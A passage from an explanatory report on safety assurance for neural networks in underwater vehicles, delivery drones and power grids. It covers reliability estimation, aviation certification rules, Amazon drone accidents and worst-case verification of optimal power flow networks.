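First, they divided the square into cells small enough for every point in a cell to have the same correct label. This relies on the observation that, in image datasets, examples with different labels always lie at least a certain distance apart. They estimated this distance from the data as 0.004013, so they gave each cell a side of 0.004, which produced 62,500 cells (250 × 250).

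The second step is to estimate how often each cell occurs. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over every recorded point and adds the bumps together. The height of the resulting surface at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ. This step needs no labels, which is an advantage underwater because a single dive can produce thousands of images that nobody has time to label.

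Third, they draw random points from each cell and count how many the network gets wrong. This measures robustness as a proportion, whereas a formal proof would establish whether any failure exists in the cell. If failures are too rare for ordinary sampling, a method called multilevel splitting breaks the problem into stages, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes six successive events that each have a one-in-ten chance.

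To count errors, they also need the correct label for each cell:

- If the cell contains labelled data, they use that label.
- If the data in the cell have conflicting labels, they assume that the network always fails there, which is cautious.
- If the cell is empty, they let the network vote on random points from it and treat the majority answer as correct.

Finally, they add up the cells and calculate an upper bound on λ from the uncertainty in both sets of estimates:

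upper bound = E[λ] + z √V[λ]

E[λ] is the estimated mean, V[λ] is its variance, and z is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence. The method gave these results on the Siemens problem and two other artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Error on test set | Average failure rate over all cells | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

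On the Siemens problem, λ is well above the simple average over cells because the network fails mostly near the boundary between the two labels, where most of the inputs also lie.

The gap between λ and the test error is more worrying. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced the first version of the model in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, where they pointed out that ordinary accuracy testing also estimates λ if the test set represents the operational profile. The two figures should roughly agree, but on the sparse dataset the test error is almost ten times λ. Dong and colleagues take the low cell failure rates as a sign that the networks are robust. A less favourable explanation is the voting in empty cells. If the network is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong label wins the vote and the method records no failures.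 This effect would be larger the sparser the data, which fits the results.

The published upper bounds also seem to contain a mistake. For the Siemens problem, the mean is 0.004891 and the bound is 0.004899. The difference is 1.96 times the published variance of 0.000004, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the bound should be about 0.0088.

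### From points to camera images

Each underwater camera image in the study has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Dividing each number's range into just two parts would give 2^196,608 cells, so the method needs shortcuts.

Dong and colleagues train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into eight numbers and reconstruct an approximate image from them. They use these numbers to estimate the profile. They then define a small region of pixel values around each reconstructed image, choose some regions at random, measure the failure rate in each and average the rates, weighted by the profile.

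This average seems to count common conditions twice. If the recorded images represent actual use, common conditions already supply more of the regions, so weighting the regions by the profile favours those conditions again. In the three-condition example, assuming cells of equal size, double counting would give 0.00043 instead of 0.00282. Engineers could avoid this by leaving out the weights, or by using them only to correct for differences between the recorded images and actual use.

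On a standard set of small photos in ten classes, the method gave a λ of 0.32 for a normally trained network. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images, reduced λ to 0.10 but raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would choose the normally trained network. Which network is better at sea depends on whether the disturbances in the test resemble those in the water.

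### A simulated dive and a real ground vehicle

Dong and colleagues simulated a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with eight thrusters, a stereo camera and sonar. It had to follow waypoints in a wave tank, recognise six objects, avoid obstacles and finish in a docking cage. Random disturbances made each dive different. The researchers collected training images for the YOLOv3 object detector in a larger simulated pool so that the network wouldn't overfit to the tank.

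Before measuring anything, the researchers analysed how a wrong output from the network could affect the rest of the vehicle. A misclassified object could lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. They proposed protections including acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects and a wider safety distance when the network is uncertain.

They also trained a detector to recognise five kinds of traffic sign for a Jackal, a real wheeled robot. The table gives average precision on test images, the same score as in the stop-sign example.

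| Vehicle and object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater: pipe | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| Underwater: gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| Underwater: gas canister | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| Underwater: oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Underwater: floating ball | 0.909 | 0.883 |
| Underwater: docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| **Underwater: mean** | **0.917** | **0.854** |
| Ground: stop sign | 0.995 | 0.791 |
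| Ground: one-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| **Ground: mean of all five signs** | **0.988** | **0.801** |

Adversarial training reduced the estimated λ of the underwater detector. The loss of accuracy was larger on the ground vehicle, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can make a network less reliable overall.

The most important change for the underwater vehicle, which the means don't show, is that its score on the docking cage fell by almost 0.2. A vehicle that can't find its dock may not come back. A certifier should therefore want a separate λ for each dangerous error. The model allows this, and Dong and colleagues say that only errors relevant to safety should count.

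Even a perfect estimate of λ would cover only classification. The detector must also place objects correctly, notice them in time and keep track of them. The researchers left methods for measuring these abilities to future work. The underwater images were also simulated, so the estimated profile describes the simulator. The researchers planned to repeat the study in a real wave tank with adjustable waves and lighting.

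### Which assumptions matter most

The cell size is uncertain because it depends on the smallest distance between examples with different labels, which can only shrink as more examples are recorded. Dong and colleagues suggest recalculating that distance as data come in and dividing the inputs into cells again if it changes much.

They also assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. That may be reasonable for sensor noise, but drifting particles and changing light alter many pixels together, so testing random changes to individual pixels could miss the patterns that confuse the detector.

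Getting an accurate profile is probably the biggest problem at sea. Developers often collect similar numbers of images of each object so that the network learns them all, which makes the data a poor guide to how often each object appears. They can correct the profile's weights using records from similar vehicles, expert judgement or new unlabelled images. None of these helps much with conditions that no vehicle has recorded, which may be among the most dangerous.

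The uncertainty calculation for the artificial datasets treats errors in different cells as independent. But if engineers underestimate how often one kind of murky water occurs, they probably underestimate similar kinds too, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. The version for images ignores the uncertainty in each region's failure rate and in the profile.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and doubt that any equally rigorous method works with weaker assumptions. The model is still useful for finding the conditions that contribute most to failures and for comparing networks. Its estimate of λ is not yet strong enough to be the main evidence for a certificate, especially when most cells are empty.

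### Combining the estimate with experience at sea

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose starting with evidence from development and updating it with operating records, using a cautious Bayesian calculation like the one for driverless cars. An operator could begin with restricted missions and relax the restrictions as dives without failures accumulate. The calculation assumes that the operational profile, meaning how and where the vehicle is used, stays constant, and the paper calls changes to it a major challenge for any argument from past use. For example, a hundred successful dives in a sheltered bay are weak evidence that the vehicle will work on its first dive under ice.

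Later research has developed parts of this approach. Huang describes extending it to motion planning. *DeepSample* (2024) is about choosing test samples to estimate a network's accuracy in operation, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide to measuring how often disturbances cause errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) addresses the quality of the operating records.

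The same ideas have spread to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an operational profile to estimate a model's failure probability and its chance of future operation without failure. It works with a range of starting beliefs, which suits cases where assessors can't justify a single figure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats a model's reliability as dependent on who uses it, as with the two operators with the same underwater vehicle.

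### Who approves underwater vehicles

Classification societies have rules for underwater vehicles, but some are older than the widespread use of deep learning. DNVGL's *Rules for Classification and Construction* (2009) cover the construction of remotely operated and autonomous submersibles, including their operating and monitoring systems. The Japanese society ClassNK published guidelines on performance and safety in 2021. DNV has had a general recommended practice on assuring AI-enabled systems since 2023.

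Classification societies now combine rules for submersibles with rules for autonomy. In May 2026, DNV gave approval in principle to a 25-metre-long, 7-metre-wide unmanned craft from the German shipbuilder TKMS. According to Naval Today's *DNV greenlights TKMS autonomous unmanned watercraft* (2026), the approval covers DNV's underwater technology rule and its guideline for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. Approval in principle applies to an early-stage design, and the craft had not yet sailed. DNV has also offered class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships since January 2025.

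Lloyd's Register launched its code for unmanned marine systems in 2017, according to JPT, a petroleum industry journal. Early certificates went to surface craft. Riviera's *First UMS certificate issued to naval unmanned mine hunting vessel* reports one for the Royal Navy's 11-metre minehunter Hydra in February 2025. Lloyd's Register is now applying the code to Herne, a very large autonomous submersible from BAE Systems. RINA's *Herne XLAUV charts new certification course* explains that the code sets performance requirements, and that Lloyd's Register's existing submersible rules give detailed technical solutions for meeting them. Herne should become the first unmanned submersible classed under those rules.

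If certification is based on performance requirements, the applicant has to show that the system meets them. An estimate of λ could be part of the evidence if it came with the profile, the number of tests in each condition and the method of labelling empty cells. British naval vehicles would need a lot of evidence, because the Ministry of Defence asks for more evidence where communication is weak.

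The voluntary code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, covers neither survey robots nor naval submersibles. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July 2026, excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service. It invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage, but only to surface ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the expected start of a mandatory version, which IMO plans to base on the voluntary one.

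## Drones and the assurance of data, training and flight limits

Classification societies mostly ask what an underwater vehicle can do. Aviation authorities also ask how engineers developed the software, and they are now starting to ask this about neural networks. Drones are a good example to study because they already fly over homes and the United States officially investigates their accidents.

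### What the networks on drones do

Operators use drones to photograph bridges, wind turbines, power lines and roofs, and to deliver small parcels. Amazon began drone deliveries near Phoenix, Arizona, in November 2024. Customers there could receive an item weighing up to 5 pounds (2.3 kg) in under an hour (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

Drones use neural networks for several purposes, and evidence for one use provides little support for another, even on the same drone with the same camera. A network that finds cracks in photographs usually runs on a computer on the ground after the flight, and an engineer reads the result. A network that spots other aircraft must do so within seconds, and its output may change the drone's course before anyone sees it. Other networks pick a landing place or steer. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation,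 and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) also treats perception, detect-and-avoid, and guidance and control as separate uses.

A missed crack is a safety failure if an engineer relies on the crack finder's report, even though the crack finder can't make the drone fall. Suppose a drone takes 4,000 photographs of a bridge, 20 of them show a crack, and the network finds 95% of the cracks, missing one. An engineer who checks only the flagged photographs can correct every false alarm but won't see the missed crack.

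EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, applies the same test to tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This would apply to a company that inspects aircraft, and EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives damage detection in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images as an example. It wouldn't apply to a bridge engineer, who has other rules on software to follow, or none.

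### How flight risk sets the evidence

Europe divides drone flights into three categories:

- In the open category, the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres, and keeps away from crowds. The operator needs no authorisation.
- The specific category covers most flights that exceed one of those limits. The operator usually needs an authorisation, which depends on a risk assessment.
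- The certified category covers flights with risks close to those of crewed aviation, such as carrying passengers, and requires a certified aircraft.

Amazon's delivery drone, the MK30, has a maximum weight of 82 pounds (37 kg), according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on one of its crashes, so it is too heavy for the open category. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American air accidents.)

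The usual risk assessment in the specific category is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities. It gives each flight a ground risk score based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It also gives the flight an air risk class, from a to d, based on the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The score and class together determine an assurance level from I to VI.

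Suppose an operator wants to inspect a chimney with a drone 80 centimetres across, beyond the pilot's sight but low enough to stay in uncontrolled airspace. Under version 2.5 of SORA, the demands depend heavily on where the chimney stands:

| | Fenced, empty site in the countryside | City street |
|---|---|---|
| People below | None | 8,000 per square kilometre |
| Ground risk score | 1 | 6 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
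| Assurance level | II | V |
| Tolerable rate of losing control | 1 in 100 flight hours | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hours without a loss needed to show it (3/n rule) | 300 | 300,000 |
| Share of potential mid-air collisions that may remain after avoidance | About two thirds | About one third |
| Evidence about the drone's design | Mostly declarations | A type certificate from EASA |

A fleet of 50 drones flying four hours a day would complete 300 hours in two days but would need more than four years to complete 300,000. A parachute proven effective can reduce the ground risk score over the street from 6 to 5 and the assurance level to IV, where EASA verifies the design without issuing a type certificate. That level requires 30,000 hours, which the same fleet would complete in 150 days. Even if the operator cleared everybody from the area, the air risk would keep the flight at level IV.

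The same network also needs different evidence in the two places. If it chooses emergency landing spots, the operator loses a drone after a bad choice over the empty site, but a bad choice over the street could send a drone weighing several kilograms into a pedestrian.

SORA doesn't cover how a drone's photographs are analysed. A drone inspecting a remote dam may need very little evidence that its flight is safe, yet a crack its network misses could endanger people downstream. Someone other than the aviation authority has to ask for evidence about the network's crack detection.

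American rules require the pilot of a drone under 55 pounds to keep it in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Amazon flies heavier drones as an air carrier, with an FAA exemption. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace most case-by-case permissions for flights beyond visual line of sight. Under the proposal, operators would need a permit for lower-risk flights and a certificate for higher-risk ones, and limits would depend on how many people live below. Makers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted industry standards, which is closer to how America regulates cars than to how it regulates airliners. Delivery firms are expanding ahead of the rule, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

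### Learning assurance step by step

Flight hours test the whole drone. EASA developed learning assurance for the network inside it. Learning assurance is planned, documented evidence about the data, the training and the trained network. EASA's reason for developing it, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), is that the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a trained network will generalise well enough.

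Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance turns the V into a W. The first half covers the data and the trained network, and the second covers the version that runs on the aircraft. This process could apply, for example, to a delivery drone that hovers over a garden while a network classifies the drop area as clear or obstructed from a camera image.

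The engineers first define the intended function. They might require the network to report "not clear" whenever a person, an animal or an object taller than 20 centimetres is within 3 metres of the drop point. With a vaguer requirement, such as "avoid people", a network could ignore dogs and garden furniture and still meet its specification. A reviewer can catch this mistake before anyone collects images.

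Engineers then describe the operating domain, which is the set of conditions the network was designed for. Nobody can trace a network's output to a written rule, so the June 2026 draft of EASA's concept paper uses the domain as a substitute, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. With a detailed description of the domain, engineers can at least show that an output arose within it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for writing such a description and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses a network to compress its tables. The result was more detailed than earlier descriptions of the same use.

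A drone can crash in a condition that its domain description leaves out. Two MK30 drones crashed in tests in December 2024 because their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, registered rain as the ground, according to DroneXL (2025). The drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet (61 metres) up. The account does not involve a neural network, but a domain description that covers rain and its effect on each sensor is meant to lead engineers to test for this failure.

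Data requirements translate the domain into a list of the data to collect. The data must be complete, covering every relevant condition, and representative, with conditions in realistic proportions. If a team films gardens only from April to September, it may have 100,000 images and none with snow. Counting the images for each condition on the list would reveal the gap before training starts, but testing on images from the same summer would not.

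The engineers also keep independent datasets for training, for choosing between candidate networks and for the final test. For the drop-area network, they should divide the data by garden, not by image, so that the same trampoline can't appear in both the training and the test images.

Training records list every data version, setting and training run, so they can expose a misleading test score. Suppose a team trains 50 networks, each of which is really 95% accurate, and tests them all on the same 400 images. If their errors are independent, chance alone will make the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, and the best score will be around 97.4%. Anyone who sees only that score will take it as the network's true accuracy. The records show that the network was the best of 50, so the team needs a fresh test set to measure its accuracy.

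When engineers verify the trained network, they check for poor results in particular conditions, sensitivity to small disturbances and unintended behaviour. If a team filmed most of its obstructed gardens in the late afternoon, the network may have learned to look for long shadows instead of obstacles. It would then do well on similar images but fail at noon. Testing each time of day separately would reveal the failure, even if the average score were high.

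The last step checks the network again after engineers convert it for the drone's own computer. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, reports that network-based aircraft products need 2 to 5 trillion operations per second for each camera, using 8-bit whole numbers. Training normally uses much finer numbers, so the conversion involves rounding. If 8 bits have to cover weights from −2 to 2, the steps between neighbouring values are 4/255, or about 0.016, and a weight of 0.007 becomes 0. Suppose a neuron adds up faint evidence of a cable from 100 pixels, each with an input of 1 and a weight of 0.007:

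```
before conversion:  100 × 1 × 0.007 = 0.7
after conversion:   100 × 1 × 0     = 0
```

The cable has disappeared. Engineers usually scale each part of a network separately to avoid losses this large, but only a comparison on the actual hardware shows whether this worked.

Timing can change as well. Flaherty describes several problems with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run many networks. Manufacturers release a new design about every 18 months and often fix faults in the driver software without announcing the fixes. Two chips sold as the same product can also differ in speed, because manufacturers disable faulty regions and data then take different routes. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second, so a correct warning can come too late. Flaherty reports that the current advice is to use programmable chips called FPGAs, which make the code easier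 to trace.

### How much data is enough

EASA's main research project on these questions was Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which looked for practical methods to assess the completeness and representativeness of data and the generalisation and robustness of models. According to EASA's *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project*, the main result of the project's first public report was an initial framework that covers most of the machine-learning steps in the W. The next phase was to try the methods on uses in air traffic control, maintenance and airworthiness.

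Generalisation is hard to guarantee from training data alone, as a standard result from statistics shows. For a network tested on n independent examples that played no part in building it, with 95% confidence:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

With 10,000 test images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. A network that gets 1% of them wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 2.2%. (Sharper formulas bring this down to about 1.2%.)

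The margin for the training images is much larger, because the training procedure has picked the network that happens to fit them best. The guarantee then has to hold for every network it could have picked. A network with a million 8-bit weights has N = 2^8,000,000 possible versions, and the formula becomes:

true error ≤ training error + √(ln(N/0.05) / 2n)

With 100,000 training images, the margin is 5.27, or 527 percentage points. The bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but using independent test data is still by far the simplest way to get a useful one.

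Both formulas assume that the images come from the conditions of actual use, so their results are only as reliable as the data is complete. Checking every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Five features with four levels each, such as light, weather, ground surface, season and type of obstacle, give 1,024 combinations. A common compromise is to cover every pair of levels from different features. There are 160 such pairs, and 16 well-chosen combinations include them all. But those 16 include only a quarter of the possible triples, so the dataset could easily lack images of a thin cable against wet leaves in low sun. Pairwise coverage is a sensible minimum, but a team that uses it to claim completeness should explain why three-way combinations don't matter.

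### Rules still in draft

EASA is turning this guidance into rules in two stages. The first is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The group that helped develop it includes the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

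The second proposal will connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, but as of September it had published neither that proposal nor its responses to comments on the first, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Until the second proposal comes out, the specifications have no direct effect on a drone maker.

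EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. The June draft of the concept paper divides the levels further, as mefby explains. The drone examples here are illustrations:

| Level | Who decides | Example on a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI only processes information in the background | Removing noise from sensor data |
| 1A | A person, with help in perceiving | Highlighting possible cracks |
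| 1B | A person, with help in choosing | Suggesting landing places to the pilot |
| 2A | The AI acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Steering along a route the pilot set |
| 2B | The AI and the person share a goal and divide the work | Searching a bridge for damage together |
| 3A | The AI, with a person who steps in when alerted | Choosing a landing place while a remote pilot handles alerts |
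| 3B | The AI, with no person involved | Choosing a landing place unsupervised |

A system's authority alone is a poor measure of the harm it could cause. The crack finder is only at Level 1A, but it could contribute to a bridge collapse. EASA therefore uses safety impact as a second criterion, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

NPA 2025-07 covers AI only up to Level 2. A delivery drone that chooses where to land without a pilot's approval seems to belong at Level 3, which only the concept paper addresses. EASA (2026) published a draft of that paper, Proposed Issue 03, in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The paper is guidance, not law.

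Mefby reports that, under the draft, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, which would reduce the demands on some networks. The reduction would never apply where a failure would be catastrophic. This removes an odd feature of certification, which considers the harm a system can do but not the accidents it prevents. However, makers may claim the safety benefit before they have measured it. The draft also allows for shadow operations, in which a system runs in real conditions to gather data, and it would be reasonable to require these before granting any reduction.

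The detailed engineering standard is also unfinished. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

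The standard's first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in use. It will also stop at level C, the same limit that Christensen and colleagues see for conventional methods. A detector can meet its threshold and still make all its errors on the same few objects, so it is too simple to call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", as the presentation does. But the standard also keeps the usual hazard analysis of the whole system, where engineers should notice such a pattern.

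The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets no detailed requirements, but it separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with low-risk uses. Flaherty describes a separate FAA framework for certifying AI in air traffic management, which the agency has tried on a tool that helps controllers choose runways. That framework checks whether a project has completed the necessary steps but doesn't itself verify the network.

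### Does a good process produce a safe network?

The aviation industry trusts process because of its long record with conventional software. It is uncertain whether that trust is justified for neural networks, and drone accidents are some of the little evidence available. The official reports on two MK30 drone accidents don't mention neural networks, so they are evidence about automated flight in general, but both show how a process can fail.

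The first was in Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025, when Amazon was testing how the drone would land in an emergency just after a delivery. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as it should have, but hit the cart on the way down. It came to rest on the ground, then unexpectedly climbed again, began to oscillate and crashed. The operator reported no mechanical fault. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

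Flawless learning assurance for an aircraft detector would not have prevented this, because the detection worked. The drone avoided a danger above by flying into one below. Engineers could have specified, trained and verified two networks, one for aircraft and one for obstacles, without deciding what the drone should do when both detect a danger. That requirement must be set for the drone as a whole. To Amazon's credit, it created this situation deliberately at a test site, where the problem could hurt nobody.

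The second accident happened during commercial deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. This account comes from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58 and found none. Between 7:30 and 8:00, a construction team put up a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the drones' base. At 9:49 an MK30 flying at about 200 feet hit the crane. While the crane operator was inspecting the damage, a second MK30 hit it.

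The crews followed the procedure, which required one scan in the morning and another around midday, so an audit of the records that morning would have found nothing wrong. But the procedure was inadequate because it assumed that a route clear at 7:00 would stay clear for about five hours. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) points out that the MK30 is also supposed to detect obstacles by itself. The NTSB's factual report doesn't explain why neither drone avoided the crane, and it gives no probable cause. Amazon resumed deliveries within days and added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

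The second collision is in some ways more informative than the first, because it shows that the second drone was not an independent safeguard. Both drones were of the same type, relied on the same morning scan, and failed in the same way within a short time.

A more recent crash may provide better evidence about obstacle detection. On 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone delivered a package in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, then hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026). It came down on a neighbour's roof, tangled in power lines, and Amazon said nobody was hurt. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that federal regulators have opened an investigation. There is no official finding yet, so it is too early to blame a neural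 network, a missing requirement or the choice of delivery point.

These accidents count against the strong claim that a good process guarantees a safe product. The weaker claim that process evidence exposes errors that tests miss still holds. Suppose the staff who label a drone's training and test images are instructed to ignore any cable less than five pixels wide, because thin cables are tedious to mark. A network that never detects a thin cable can then get a perfect test score, and more test images labelled the same way would not reveal the fault. A reviewer who compares the instructions with the intended function could find it in an afternoon.

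## Power grids and limits that must never be broken

Engineers can describe a safe power grid precisely, because its limits are numbers connected by well-known equations. This makes grids one of the best places to prove things about neural networks. Proofs are harder for a drone's vision system, since nobody can fully describe what a thin cable looks like to its camera. But a large grid has thousands of limits, and a neural network that meets nearly all of them can still cause a blackout.

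### The physical limits

Grid operators have to keep within four kinds of limit:

- **Balance:** Power stations must supply what customers use, plus what the lines lose as heat, at every moment. If supply falls short, generators slow down and the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America).
- **Line flow:** Every line has a rated flow. Above it, the line heats up and sags, and protective equipment may switch it off.
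- **Voltage:** It has to stay in a band around its nominal value, often within 5% to 10%. Outside that band, generators and other equipment disconnect to protect themselves.
- **Loss of one element:** The grid must stay within its limits after losing any single major line, generator or transformer. Engineers call this the N-1 rule.

The N-1 rule limits how much power the grid can carry long before anything is overloaded. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 60 MW each. If one fails, the other has to carry 120 MW. The operator can therefore send only 100 MW through the pair, not 200.

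A grid can collapse very quickly once several limits are broken together. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, gives the sequence to the second in its official investigation report, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The last entry comes from the investigators' earlier factual report, which Enlit quotes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
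| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The remaining direct-current lines to France trip, and both countries' grids collapse |

The whole sequence took 26 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Rising voltage made generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage up further. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch it on by hand and didn't have time. The investigators identified many interacting causes, and AI was not among them. But if a neural network advising or controlling a grid made a bad decision, nobody could notice, understand and reverse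 it in 26 seconds.

### What grid operators use

Neural networks could do four jobs on a grid. They can forecast demand, wind, sun or battery charge. They can detect faults in equipment or data. They can also advise control-room staff or control generators and switches directly.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, described its own uses of these technologies. ERCOT manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand and roughly 1,250 generating units.

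| Job | Example | Status at ERCOT in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Battery charge and large flexible loads, up to a week ahead | In use |
| Fault detection | Wrong input data that distorts market prices | In development |
| Fault detection | Finding where oscillations start | Possible future use |
| Advice | Suggesting actions during an emergency | Possible future use |
| Advice or control | Faster calculation of safe generator settings | Possible future use |
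| Direct control | Switching equipment without a person | None reported |

Deep learning has a small part even in forecasting. Most of ERCOT's forecasting models are decision trees or similar methods, and the main forecast averages their results. A deep network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. This is a sensible way to limit the effect of one bad model, although a network has the fewest examples to learn from in extreme weather.

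ERCOT's main obstacle is its data, much of which it calls incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. It also says its experts hesitate to trust recommendations they can't understand. PJM (2024), which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, reached a similar conclusion from its own experiments, writing that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". Direct control of a transmission grid by a neural network was still a research subject in 2026.

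### Why a small average error can be dangerous

Much of that research concerns optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest safe output for every generator:

```
minimise     total cost of generation
subject to   supply and demand balance at every bus
             minimum ≤ output ≤ maximum      for every generator
             |flow| ≤ rated flow             for every line
             minimum ≤ voltage ≤ maximum     at every bus
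```

A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The full AC calculation is nonlinear and slow, so operators often use a simplified linear version, called DC, that treats voltages as constant. ERCOT says it has to limit how many situations it studies in real time because the version that also allows for failures takes so long. On a grid with 3,000 lines, the N-1 rule alone requires 3,000 checks.

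A neural network trained on solved examples can take the demand at every bus and approximate the correct setting for every generator. Researchers usually report the network's average error, which is a poor measure of safety.

Suppose a neural network sets a generator's output 1,000 times. One setting is 40 MW too high and the other 999 are off by about 0.46 MW each, so the average error is 0.5 MW. If a nearby line has 10 MW to spare and all the extra power goes through it, the bad setting overloads the line by 30 MW. Even if half the extra power takes another route, the overload is 10 MW. At one setting every five minutes, the network would make 1,000 settings in about three and a half days.

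### Proving the worst case

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* how large the gap between average and worst case can be. They trained small networks, with three layers of 50 neurons, on the DC version of optimal power flow for several standard test grids. Each customer load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They drew 100,000 combinations of loads and used 80% for training and the rest for testing.

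Next they searched for the worst case over every permitted combination. They encoded the neurons as constraints, as in the safety proof for the small obstacle detector, but had the solver find the largest violation of a limit rather than check whether one exists. The table shows how far the networks' settings exceeded a generator's limits, averaged over five training runs.

| Test grid | Total demand at full load | Average over test cases | Worst of all 100,000 samples | Proven worst case |
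|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 1,251 MW | 0.24 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW |
| 118 buses | 4,242 MW | 8.2 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 300 buses | 23,526 MW | 15 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the networks' average error was 0.31% of the generators' range. Yet some combination of loads leads to a violation of 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's demand. None of the 100,000 samples produced a violation close to that size.

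One reason is that errors accumulate. The neural network doesn't set the output of every generator, because one generator has to balance total supply and demand. If the other 18 generators are each set 5 MW too low, the balancing generator has to supply an extra 90 MW. In 18 of the 35 networks that Venzke and colleagues analysed, the worst violation occurred at this generator.

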